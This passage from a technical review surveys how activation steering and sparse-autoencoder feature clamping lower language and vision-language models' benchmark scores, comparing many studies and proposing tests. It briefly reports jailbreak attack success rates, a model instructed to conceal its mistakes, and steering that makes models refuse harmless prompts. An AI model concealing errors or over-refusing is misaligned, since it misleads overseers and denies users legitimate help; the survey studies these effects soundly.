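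A good fit is weak evidence for the explanation, though, because the validity curve has three adjustable constants on each side of zero and the utility formula adds two more. Nobody measured the region itself. When m₀ is zero and m is small, D(m) is approximately 1 − pm²/L, which has the same quadratic shape as the second-order estimate, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the start of the curve.

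The utility formula also assumes there is no slope, although multi-task theory gives reason to look for one. That may be reasonable for general coherence, but performance on tasks such as reading a sign or adding two numbers could have a slope of its own. The measure of utility is also narrow. It is the combined probability of two prepared answers, one for the concept and one against it, so a shift towards an equally good third wording counts as a loss.

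A peak in the steered behaviour also does not show that activations have left their normal region. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived such peaks in their idealised model, which has no normal region to leave. Steering in that model multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) before rescaling. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and M values of 0, 1 and 2. At α = 1, the middle token rises from 30% to 38%. At α = 3, it falls to 13% because the third token rises to 86%. A moderately favoured token, such as the natural opening of a polite refusal, can therefore become less likely when steering is too strong. The peak comes at a different α in each context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

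*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a peak in Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K and a commonsense test when the model was steered with a vector meant to improve reasoning. Accuracy rose smoothly with α, then began to fall at 0.5, the strongest setting. The paper suggests that distorted activations are the likely cause, but a task loss that initially falls with α and has positive curvature would produce the same pattern.

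*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct support. It fitted a curved path through activations for ordered concepts such as days of the week. Steering along the path moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next and kept outputs close to those of the unsteered model, while steering in a straight line led to unusual outputs. Staying near normal activations therefore helped on these simple tasks, but the results don't show how much a safety vector would damage arithmetic or reading.

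*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) found that in models that generate music, sound quality fell as global steering became stronger, but hardly changed at any strength when the edit was localised. Unfamiliar activations are evidently not always harmful, but this doesn't rule the explanation out, because a localised edit also changes less of the computation.

### Edits of the same size with different damage

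If distance from the original activation determined the damage, two edits that changed its length and angle equally would do similar harm. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B. They subtracted one sparse autoencoder feature, three features together, or a random direction, and chose strengths that gave the edited activations nearly the same geometry. Three of the six prompts asked about the model's interests, and the others asked for a soup recipe, an explanation of how a car engine works, and instructions for changing a tyre.

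| Edit | Length after ÷ before | Cosine with original | Answers with placeholder text | Word variety relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 0.56 |
| One feature | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 0.65 |
| Random direction | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.65 |

Removing the three features often left the outline of an answer in place but filled it with meaningless codes. For instance, a recipe still had a line for the main ingredient, but with "Vc. 100+" after the word "tomato". Random directions almost never did this. On the recipe prompt, the codes appeared in 4 of 12 answers with the three features removed and in 2 of 400 with a random direction.

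The amount and kind of damage also depended on which features were removed, even when the edits were the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen removed five other sets of three features, matched for size. None of the 360 answers contained the codes, but between 8% and 54% of each set's answers broke down in other ways, such as repeating a word many times. Removing the original three features caused such breakdowns in only 4% of answers.

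The size of the edit still mattered, since even random directions reduced word variety on Qwen by about a third. On Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced it by only 6 to 10%, while subtracting features at similar geometry reduced it by about 70%. Large edits therefore seem to cause substantial general damage in Qwen but little in Llama.

These results count against a simple version of the off-distribution explanation. If normal activations occupy a low-dimensional region, a random direction should point almost entirely out of it, while a direction learned from real activations should lie at least partly within it. The random edit should therefore do more harm, but it did less. A more careful version of the explanation could still be right, because edits with the same length and angle can end at different distances from the normal region, and subtracting a large amount of a feature may produce combinations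 that never occur naturally.

The evidence also has limits for safety work. The edits were very strong, with vectors more than half as long as the average prompt activation, and none used a safety direction. The placeholder result is based on seven answers, and the difference between removing three features and removing one is uncertain.

### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic language, using:

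h' = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here r is the activation's original length, v is the steering direction, and u is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to v. γ is the cosine between the new activation and v, and β scales the length. For example, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the activation rotates to 60° from v and keeps its length.

The steered concepts depended almost entirely on direction. A linear classifier recognised them about as well after every activation had been scaled to length 1, and its accuracy was near chance when it received only the length. But length had a large effect on the damage. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered value, averaged over models and concepts:

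| γ | Length × 0.9 | Length unchanged | Length × 1.2 | Gain in steered behaviour, length unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 points |

Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the desired behaviour by less than one point and more than quadrupled perplexity. Above 0.5, both got worse.

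The loss grows close to quadratically with γ. Taking logarithms of the averages with length unchanged gives rises in the loss of about 0.10, 0.54, 2.08 and 5.02. The rise becomes about 53 times larger as γ increases sevenfold, and quadratic growth would make it 49 times larger. This check is rough because the worst cases dominate an average of perplexity ratios, but the curve shows no sign of levelling off in this range.

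Distance alone does not easily explain the effect of length. At γ = 0.7, an activation that starts perpendicular to v moves by 0.72 of its original length when β = 0.9, by 0.76 when β = 1 and by 0.85 when β = 1.2. Yet the damage was greatest at β = 0.9 and least at β = 1.2.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered concept. That can't be the whole reason, because later layers rescale an activation before processing it, so the next layer receives the same input whatever β is. The length matters when that layer adds its correction to the residual stream, because the correction is smaller relative to a longer activation. A layer that responds badly to a steered input would then do less harm, although the experiments don't test this.

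Keeping an activation's length fixed did not by itself prevent damage. When Aparin and Gaintseva added an ordinary steering vector and then restored the original length, the results hardly changed. Methods that kept the length but rotated each activation by a different amount gave quite different perplexities.

The same experiments suggest that larger models don't always tolerate steering better, and can be more fragile at the same angle. At γ = 0.5 with length unchanged, perplexity rose 19-fold on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with an average of 8-fold. This is only one model, and at γ = 0.1 it did slightly better than average.

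Relative strength is based on an average activation length, so it is less reliable when that length varies widely across prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation of the length at the last prompt token was 53% of the mean, compared with 6 to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models. A fixed vector is therefore a much stronger edit on some Gemma prompts than on others.

### Why some directions are fragile

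Another of Aparin and Gaintseva's tests comes close to measuring curvature directly. They fixed the activation's length and its cosine with v, then rotated the rest of the activation by a small angle. Perplexity rose by 5 to 6% for a rotation of 0.1 radians (about 6°) and by 22 to 23% for 0.2 radians. The rise in the loss was nearly the same in both directions and about four times as large when the angle doubled, as expected from a curvature term with no slope.

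Rotating activations by 0.2 radians towards the directions in which they vary most raised perplexity by 32 to 43%, compared with 15 to 21% for random directions. There were only two test cases of each.

The steep directions that Azizi and colleagues attribute to the later layers may explain such differences. The effects of moving an activation along one of these directions also vary between inputs.

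Azizi and colleagues removed the 15 steepest directions from each steering vector. This typically removed 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, and the cosine between the old and new vectors stayed above 0.974, but curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of four. On Llama, the edit also shrank the gap between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. So two vectors with nearly the same length and direction can disturb a model by very different amounts.

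FishBack, the low-curvature method of Wang and colleagues, gives a similar result. In early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, standard directions caused 1.8 to 3.6 times as much unwanted change as FishBack's for the same effect on the target.

It is less clear how to recognise fragile directions with little compute. Azizi and colleagues found that the steepest directions overlapped with the directions of greatest variation no more than expected by chance, but Aparin and Gaintseva found that rotating towards high-variation directions did the most harm. Both results may hold, because one study measured loss on a steered behaviour and the other on general text. A developer worried about reading or arithmetic would have to measure curvature on that task.

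### What a dose–response curve would show

The explanations cover different parts of the loss. As in the second-order estimate, a task's slope along v matters most under weak steering and curvature at moderate strengths. Curvature also accounts for the difference between directions of equal size. Leaving the normal range is most plausible as an account of the general breakdown under very strong steering, including the part that random vectors cause. Each would leave a different mark on a curve of task loss against α:

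| Source of the loss | Near α = 0 | As α grows | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | A straight line; reversing α turns a loss into a gain | Curvature increasingly hides it | Little slope on average |
| Curvature along v | Flat at zero, then grows as α², equally for both signs | Grows quickly until the estimate stops holding | Less damage if v contains steep directions |
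| Leaving the normal range | Little change while activations stay near normal | Many tasks worsen around the same strength, then level off | Similar or greater damage |

The last column is the most useful because the curves can look alike. Tasks may also seem to fail at different strengths only because some require longer answers, which give errors more chances to build up. Comparing tasks with answers of similar length would reduce this problem.

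Raj's design already includes nine strengths, both signs and three benchmarks. But it keeps only the worst of three lower bounds at each strength, which works for enforcing a budget but hides whether the tasks decline together. A developer could plot a separate curve for each task and run random vectors of the same length on the same questions to see how much of the loss is specific to the safety direction and how much any edit of that size would cause.

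## Choosing the text tests: knowledge, reasoning and coherence

Published estimates of how much steering lowers a model's scores on text tests range from almost nothing to nearly the entire score. Some of this variation reflects real differences in damage, because the edits differ in method and strength. But the tests also differ, and a developer who picks the wrong one can miss a large loss.

### Small losses, and tests that couldn't show large ones

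Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report one of the lower estimates in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters by adding difference-of-averages vectors for traits such as sycophancy and "self-awareness". The edits were strong enough to raise the success rate of simple attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lower it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

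To check for lost capability, Li and colleagues ran MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short open answers. They tested three of the vectors in both directions, making 36 comparisons with the unsteered model on each test. TriviaQA scores never changed by more than 3.7 points, and MMLU scores stayed within 5 points of the unsteered model's in 29 of the 36 comparisons. They conclude that steering preserves general capabilities.

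All seven exceptions come from two models. Llama 2 7B scored lower on MMLU under every edit, by 3.6 to 8.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher under five of the six, by as much as 12.3 points.

The low unsteered scores are a bigger worry. Qwen2.5-7B started at 46.1 on MMLU, well below the 66.6 of the 3-billion-parameter version and the 73.5 that Sun and colleagues measured for a Qwen2.5-7B model. The scoring probably missed many of its correct answers, so the 12-point gain may only reflect a change in how it formatted them. Gemma 7B started at 22.0, which is worse than guessing among four options, so the test could not show whether the edits damaged its knowledge. Its score stayed at exactly 22.0 under all six edits.

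The TriviaQA scores of the four Qwen models changed by less than 0.1 points under every edit. That is odd, because almost any edit flips a few answers. Perhaps the vector never reached the tokens that determined the answers. The paper says in one place that the vector is applied to the prompt's tokens, and in another that it is applied to the positions after the prompt.

Only the MMLU results on four models are therefore informative. The largest losses on these models were 0.1, 1.5, 3.2 and 8.5 points, which is still reassuring for three of the four.

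### Asking for written reasoning

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses on the same benchmark. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several sparse autoencoder features. They used 14 such requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The model had to write out its reasoning before answering in a marked format. A language model then rated each response for coherence and for how well it fitted the request.

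| Llama model and method | Accuracy (%) | Coherence (1–5) | Fit to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 64.1 | 4.57 | 2.78 |
| 8B, request in the prompt | 66.2 | 4.63 | 2.98 |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3 | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| 8B, both | 52.9 | 2.52 | 3.86 |
| 70B, no request | 85.5 | 4.95 | 3.09 |
| 70B, request in the prompt | 86.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4 | 3.89 | 3.57 |
| 70B, both | 79.0 | 4.41 | 3.33 |

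The paper's headline figures, falls from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, compare steering with prompting. When the baseline is instead the model with no request, steering lowers the score by 17.8 points on the 8B model and 12.1 points on the 70B model.

Prompting didn't reduce capabilities, but it also barely changed the behaviour. On the 70B model, it raised the score for fit to the request by only 0.02 points. Sprejer and colleagues tested steering only at the tool's default strength, so their figures don't compare the two methods at equal effect. A fairer test would weaken the steering until it changed the behaviour no more than the prompt did.

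Accuracy varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. On the 8B model, steering towards concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers left accuracy at about 61%. Steering towards humour cut it to 32.2%, and towards educational answers to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing.

Lost knowledge cannot account for all of the fall in accuracy to 24.7%. A response without the marked answer counted as wrong, and Sprejer and colleagues found that such responses tended to be incoherent. Adding the educational request to the prompt while steering raised accuracy to 50.9%. A sentence in the prompt is unlikely to restore knowledge that steering has removed, but it could well help a model finish its answer in the right form.

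### Edits that land on harmless tokens

A large MMLU loss can also occur while the model still writes fluently. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B instructions to conceal its own mistakes, then steered it back towards honesty. They compared three ways of using the direction v. The first adds the same vector to every token. The other two change a token only if its component along v falls below a boundary m, which a classifier learned from honest and dishonest answers:

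Target: h' = h + (s − v·h)v

Mirror: h' = h + 2α(m − v·h)v

The target method moves every such token to the same value s, while the mirror method moves each one in proportion to its distance below the boundary. If m = 0, s = 20 and α = 4, a token at −0.1, barely on the wrong side, moves by 20.1 under the target method and by 0.8 under the mirror method.

For each method, Herbster and colleagues looked for the setting that gave the most honesty while keeping coherence at or above 90% of its normal level. The honesty and coherence scores below are out of 100 and come from the scenarios with dishonest instructions. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU.

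| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Same vector everywhere | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

The target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, which Herbster and colleagues attribute to the position of the boundary. Tokens from ordinary exam questions fall near or below it, so the method corrects text that contains no dishonesty. The corrections were large because the chosen setting put s 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same method preserved capabilities.

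The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Adding the same vector everywhere also edits every harmless token, yet it did slightly less damage. The size of the edits to those tokens must matter as well as their number, which would also explain why the mirror method did so little damage. But the mirror method also restored the least honesty, so part of its advantage may just be weaker steering.

The coherence column matters most for choosing tests. A coherence rating of 87, only slightly below the normal 94 or 95, accompanied the loss of a fifth of the model's correct MMLU answers. Coherence and accuracy fell together in Sprejer and colleagues' data, but a developer can't assume they always will.

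### The cost of the autoencoder and the cost of steering

An earlier study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), had found this kind of trade-off for refusal. The researchers trained an autoencoder on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked at which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for a Molotov cocktail, and picked the one that most increased refusals when they clamped it, or held it at a high value.

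| Clamp value | Refused, unsafe prompts | Refused, safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0 | 35.6 |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the lower scores come from wrong answers. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other, which may reflect a bias towards that letter more than a loss of knowledge. Shuffling the options would help to distinguish the two.

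An autoencoder rebuilds the activation h imperfectly as ĥ, so passing ĥ to the next layer could harm the model even without steering. Adding a plain vector doesn't carry this risk. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the model on ĥ with no feature clamped, MMLU fell by 2.3 points, while GSM8K rose by 3.2. Reconstruction error therefore explains at most a small part of the damage.

In the main experiments, it should have dropped out altogether, because they added the reconstruction error h − ĥ back in. If feature i has value z and direction d, clamping it to c then gives:

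h' = ĥ + (c − z)d + (h − ĥ) = h + (c − z)d

Clamping the refusal feature to a value c is the same as adding it with strength c − z, where z is its current activation. On a harmful prompt, the feature is already active, so the edit is smaller. On an arithmetic problem, z is probably close to zero, so the edit is close to its full strength even though there is nothing to refuse.

Clamping a feature unrelated to safety, one for Western philosophy, could lower the benchmark scores even more than clamping the refusal feature did. The strength of the clamping made a great difference, however. With two refusal features clamped at 4, the success rate of attacks that append machine-optimised text fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU lost 3.0 points and GSM8K gained 2.0.

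### Side effects that exams miss

Exams in knowledge and reasoning can also look stable while other behaviour shifts. SteeringSafety, the benchmark of Siu and colleagues, covers nine areas: refusal, explicit and implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgement. It measures the side effects of steering one area by the changes on all the data sets outside it:

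entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y_steered − y)²]

Here y is the score on a data set before steering, and n is the number of data sets. Suppose four scores change by −10, +10, 0 and 0 points. Entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7.1, and it would be the same if both changes were losses. Squaring also gives large changes extra weight, so four changes of 5 points give an entanglement of only 5, even though their total size is the same. The measure is useful for spotting instability, but a developer who wants to know how much capability steering removed needs the signed changes.

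Averaged over methods, entanglement was highest for social behaviour, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, and for moral and political judgement. In these areas it exceeded 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed below 2 points for reasoning on every model.

Steering vectors meant to reduce one kind of hallucination, contradicting the text the model had been given, also made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Side effects also varied with the steering method. Two methods for stopping Llama from inventing facts both worked, but one also reduced contradictions of the given text and the other increased them.

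A weak effect on the target behavior does not guarantee weak side effects. Steering against bias never closed more than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, yet it changed hallucination rates on Gemma and Qwen.

The apparent stability of reasoning calls for caution because Siu and colleagues tested it mostly with multiple-choice questions. By default, they also rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions for the first answer token too much on harmless instructions. An edit that passes this filter will probably also leave a one-letter exam answer unchanged. Removing the filter often more than doubled overall entanglement.

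### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Edit | How the strength was set | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Added vector | Fixed multipliers up to 1.5 | Multiple choice; short facts | MMLU −8.5 to +12.3 |
| Siu and colleagues | Five methods | Best result that passed the filter | Mostly multiple choice | Reasoning changes below 2 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Added or selective, for honesty | Most honesty at normal coherence | Multiple choice | MMLU −3 to −16 |
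| O'Brien and colleagues | One clamped feature | Chosen for refusals | Short for MMLU; worked solutions for GSM8K | MMLU −10 to −33; GSM8K −13 to −47 |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Several features | Tool's default | Written reasoning, then a marked answer | MMLU −12 to −18 |

The strength of the edits explains much of the difference between the studies' results. The study that filtered out disruptive edits found the smallest changes, and the one that chose its clamp for its effect on refusals found the largest. Within single studies, stronger edits also did more harm. None of the five studies reports strength as a fraction of the activation's length in its main results, so they can't all be compared on one scale.

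The method also matters. Herbster and colleagues tested three methods with the same direction, model and benchmark, and the score fell by between 3 and 16 points depending on the method. Model size is a weaker explanation. The 70B model lost less than the 8B one under Auto Steer, but Sprejer and colleagues suspect that the default strength may have been milder for the 70B model. Herbster and colleagues' 70B model lost more than most of the small models that Li and colleagues steered.

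The effect of the answer format is harder to isolate. The largest MMLU loss with written reasoning, 17.8 points, is close to the largest that Herbster and colleagues found on MMLU with a different edit. To measure the format's effect, a developer would have to keep the edit and the questions the same and change only the answer format.

### Do errors build up over long answers?

Interventions sometimes harm worked mathematics far more than recall. Raj's edits lowered GSM8K scores by about 10 points, even though they had stayed within a 3-point limit on losses in MMLU. This is probably because errors accumulate. If steering adds a small risk of a fatal mistake at each token, a 100-token solution runs that risk 100 times, compared with once for a one-letter answer.

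O'Brien and colleagues' results for one refusal feature in Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough check:

| Clamp value | Refused, unsafe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1 | 67.5% | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| 2 | 76.5% | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3 | 82.2% | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 84.5% | 40.0 | 0.4 |

The top rows of the table don't fit simple accumulation, which predicts that longer answers lose more accuracy at every steering strength. GSM8K scores rose at first while MMLU scores fell, and at a clamp of 2 GSM8K had still lost less than MMLU. This pattern looks more like the second-order estimate for a task with a favourable slope, where weak steering helps until the curvature term outweighs the slope. A second refusal feature produced the same early rise.

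The GSM8K collapse is also too sudden to be explained by a small added risk of error at each token. If solutions are 100 tokens long, the scores imply an added risk of about 0.03% per token at a clamp of 2 and about 2.4% at a clamp of 3. The risk would have to grow 80-fold when the clamp rises by half, whereas quadratic growth would only slightly more than double it. A 2.4% risk on a single token would also reduce the number of correct MMLU answers by only about 2%, but the measured drop was 22%.

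A runaway process fits better, in which the steered model continues from its own odd text while the edit keeps changing its activations. This would also produce the growing gap between steered and unsteered predictions that Azizi and colleagues measured. Herbster and colleagues saw something similar over ten-turn conversations when they steered Llama towards compassion. When they applied the same vector to every token, coherence declined, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. With the mirror method, neither coherence nor repetition got noticeably worse.

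Reasoning scores don't always fall more than knowledge scores. Clamping a different refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini at 12 lowered MMLU by 11.3 points and GSM8K by 5.6. Raw points also understate losses on multiple-choice tests like MMLU, where guessing alone gives a score of 25. Clamping the main feature at 12 cut Phi-3's margin over guessing on MMLU by 75% and its GSM8K score by 57%.

So a build-up of errors probably contributes to the collapse under strong steering, but it doesn't explain the general pattern of losses. Researchers could test for a build-up directly by having the unsteered model write the first half of each solution and the steered model finish it. Accuracy should recover as the steered model writes less if errors build up, but even a short steered ending should go wrong if the edit damages arithmetic itself.

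### A set of tests to run

A careful evaluator would start with the unsteered model and check that its scores are well above chance and close to published ones. Two more baselines are worth the trouble: a prompt that asks for the same behaviour, and a random vector of the same length. An autoencoder needs a third, with reconstruction switched on and nothing clamped. Then, at several strengths on either side of the intended one:

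1. Run MMLU twice on the same questions, once with a letter as the whole answer and once with written reasoning. Shuffle the options, and count missing or unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
2. Run TriviaQA or a similar test of short open answers, where guessing earns almost nothing.
3. Run GSM8K with full solutions, and record how long the answers are and how many never finish. In the Llama table, going from a clamp of 2.5 to 3 bought 2 points of refusals and cost 54 points of arithmetic.
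4. Hold conversations of ten or so turns, and track coherence and repetition by turn.
5. Ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, to measure over-refusal.
6. Test flattery, bias and political answers, and report each change with its sign.

A model that accepts images needs image tests as well, since ASTRA's damage to reading would not appear in any of these scores.

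The number of questions matters as much as the choice of tests. Suppose an edit turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, so there is no net loss. A test with 171 questions, the number Sprejer and colleagues used, can't rule out a 3-point loss in accuracy. Ruling that out takes about 430 questions, and a developer who wants to test each subject or type of problem separately needs that many for each one.

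## Testing perception and grounding in vision-language models

ASTRA's subscores on MM-Vet are easier to interpret once the size of its edits is clear.

### How ASTRA edits an activation

ASTRA's direction, v, is the average change that the 15 most harmful tokens in each altered image make to the last token's activation, scaled to length 1. To find those tokens, Wang and colleagues hid a random set of image tokens 96 times per image and recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure" each time. They fitted a linear model to the results and kept the 15 tokens that raised this probability most. To compute the centre, h₀, they asked the model what each of 21 ordinary photographs was about and averaged the activations of the tokens it generated.

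While the model writes an answer, ASTRA changes the activation h of each new token:

c = cosine between (h − h₀) and v

h' = h − α · max(c, 0) · |h| · v

Suppose h has length 50 and lies 30 away from the centre, with c = 0.1. Its component along v, measured from the centre, is 3. With α = 1, ASTRA subtracts 5. With α = 5, it subtracts 25 and the component becomes −22. So at high strengths, ASTRA removes the harmful component and also pushes the activation far past the centre.

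The edit's size is α × c times the activation's length. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude and is positive half the time. An activation with that cosine would change by 8% of its length at α = 5 and by 78% at α = 50. Real activations aren't random, but the calculation shows how a high α could damage harmless answers.

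The direction v may also contain ordinary visual information. The subtraction compares an image with and without some of its patches, so the difference includes whatever visible patches usually add. Wang and colleagues also compared the whole image with an empty one. On Qwen2-VL, under the weakest attack, the resulting vector lowered the toxicity score from 50.5 to 37.7, while the vector from selected patches lowered it to 15.5. Selecting patches evidently makes the direction more specific to harm, but it may not remove all the ordinary visual information.

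### Which skills fell on LLaVA-1.5-7B

When Park and colleagues ran ASTRA on this model, they tried four layers and several strengths. They chose layer 20 instead of the original layer 14, with α = 5, because these settings made the FigStep attack fail often without lowering the MM-Vet total much. This tuning did not protect the individual skills that MM-Vet measures.

They compared ASTRA with six other defences. AutoSteer also steers, but only when a detector rates the input as risky. MoRAS is Park and colleagues' own method. The other four don't edit activations to steer the model:

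- The FigStep defence, from the paper that introduced the attack, adds a safety instruction to the prompt.
- CoCA adds such an instruction and also adjusts the next-token scores.
- ECSO has the model check its own answer and, if the answer is harmful, try again with a caption instead of the image.
- ETA checks answers with a separate model and revises the harmful ones.

| Defence | Total | Reading text | Recognition | Spatial | Generation | Knowledge | Mathematics |
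|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 26.7 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 11.5 |
| ASTRA | 28.9 | 18.5 | 42.6 | 22.9 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 7.7 |
| AutoSteer | 29.3 | 26.9 | 38.0 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 11.5 |
| MoRAS | 30.5 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 25.6 | 21.0 | 16.4 | 11.5 |
| CoCA | 28.9 | 24.7 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 7.7 |
| FigStep prompt | 29.5 | 24.1 | 39.6 | 27.5 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 7.7 |
| ECSO | 30.3 | 26.9 | 40.8 | 26.8 | 21.1 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
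| ETA | 30.4 | 24.9 | 41.1 | 28.0 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 7.7 |

ASTRA and CoCA have the same total, but ASTRA loses 8.4 points in reading and gains 1.6 in recognition, while CoCA loses a little over 2 points in each. AutoSteer loses 3.0 points in recognition and none in reading. A developer comparing only the totals would rate all three about the same, but ASTRA would be a much worse choice for an app that reads labels.

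Refusals probably don't explain most of the drop in reading performance under ASTRA. On XSTest, a set of harmless text prompts that sound dangerous, LLaVA refused 5.4% of prompts with ASTRA, compared with 4.0% without a defence and 62.4% with AutoSteer. But XSTest contains no images, so confirming this would require checking the model's answers to the reading questions.

### How many answers changed

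The mathematics column gives much less evidence than it seems to. Every mathematics score that Park and colleagues report, across all the models, fits a set of 26 questions graded in tenths of a point. Three correct answers out of 26 give 11.5 and two give 7.7, so losing one correct answer would produce the fall that ASTRA shares with three other defences.

The same arithmetic can't recover the number of reading questions, because with a larger set almost any score fits. A fall of 8.4 points is equivalent to losing 8.4 full answers per 100 questions, but the scores alone don't show how many answers got worse and how many improved. If about eight got worse and none improved, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 25 got worse and 17 improved, the net loss would be about the same but could easily be chance.

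None of the six other defences changed the reading score by more than 2.8 points, so a fall of 8.4 points is probably a real loss rather than ordinary variation.

The skill scores also overlap, because one MM-Vet question can test several skills. If the model misreads a price and then uses it in a sum, that one mistake can lower its reading, spatial and mathematics scores. The falls in those three columns are therefore not independent evidence.

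Results can also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested ECSO on the same model and benchmark as Park and colleagues. Both groups report a total score of 30.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B without protection, but with ECSO, Park and colleagues report 30.3 and Zou and colleagues report 25.4. This 4.9-point gap is three times ASTRA's overall loss.

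### Where the pattern fails

Park and colleagues ran ASTRA on four more models. The table shows the change in each score, with α in brackets where they report it:

| Model | Layer (α) | Recognition | Reading text | Knowledge | Generation | Spatial | Mathematics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 (5) | +1.6 | −8.4 | +1.5 | −4.3 | −3.8 | −3.8 | −1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20 | +2.0 | −4.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −3.2 | −3.5 | −0.8 |
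| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 12 (50) | −18.8 | −10.8 | −19.4 | −22.0 | −11.1 | +11.9 | −15.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 12 (50) | −13.8 | −1.4 | −9.4 | −11.7 | 0.0 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 20 (10) | −5.0 | +1.9 | −7.9 | −9.8 | +3.6 | +5.8 | −2.3 |

The two LLaVA-1.5 models, which are closely related, are the only ones in which reading falls while recognition rises. In the other three, recognition, knowledge and generation fall more than reading does, and InternLM's reading score rises. ASTRA causes uneven losses in every model, but the most affected skills differ between models, so it doesn't consistently damage reading in particular.

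The two models with α = 50 have by far the largest overall losses, as expected from the larger edits. But Park and colleagues also steered those two at an earlier layer, so the strength of the edits may not be the only cause.

Defences that don't steer activations can do just as much damage. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the FigStep prompt lowered the total score by 9.7 points and CoCA lowered it by 10.0, both more than ASTRA did. The prompt cut reading from 40.8 to 32.0 and mathematics from 22.7 to 3.8. On InternLM, the prompt lowered recognition by 8.0 points but raised reading by 3.3. Uneven visual losses are therefore not specific to activation edits, so a developer needs to test a safety prompt on the same questions as a baseline.

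ASTRA may stop FigStep attacks partly by making the model worse at reading. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ASTRA cut FigStep's success rate by 45 points, but cut the success rates of SPA-VL and JOOD, two other sets of harmful image requests, by only 6 to 7 points. This fits that explanation, but the gap could also arise because Park and colleagues tuned ASTRA against FigStep. On InternLM, FigStep's success rate fell from 22.6% to 14.6% even though the model's reading improved, so worse reading can't be the whole explanation.

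### Short answers can hide the damage

On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, ASTRA lowered the MM-Vet total from 52.8 to 37.1. A developer who ran only GQA and Sci-QA would have missed most of this loss. The model's score on GQA, which asks short questions about objects and their relations, fell only from 62.8 to 62.3, and its score on Sci-QA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 94.4 to 92.7.

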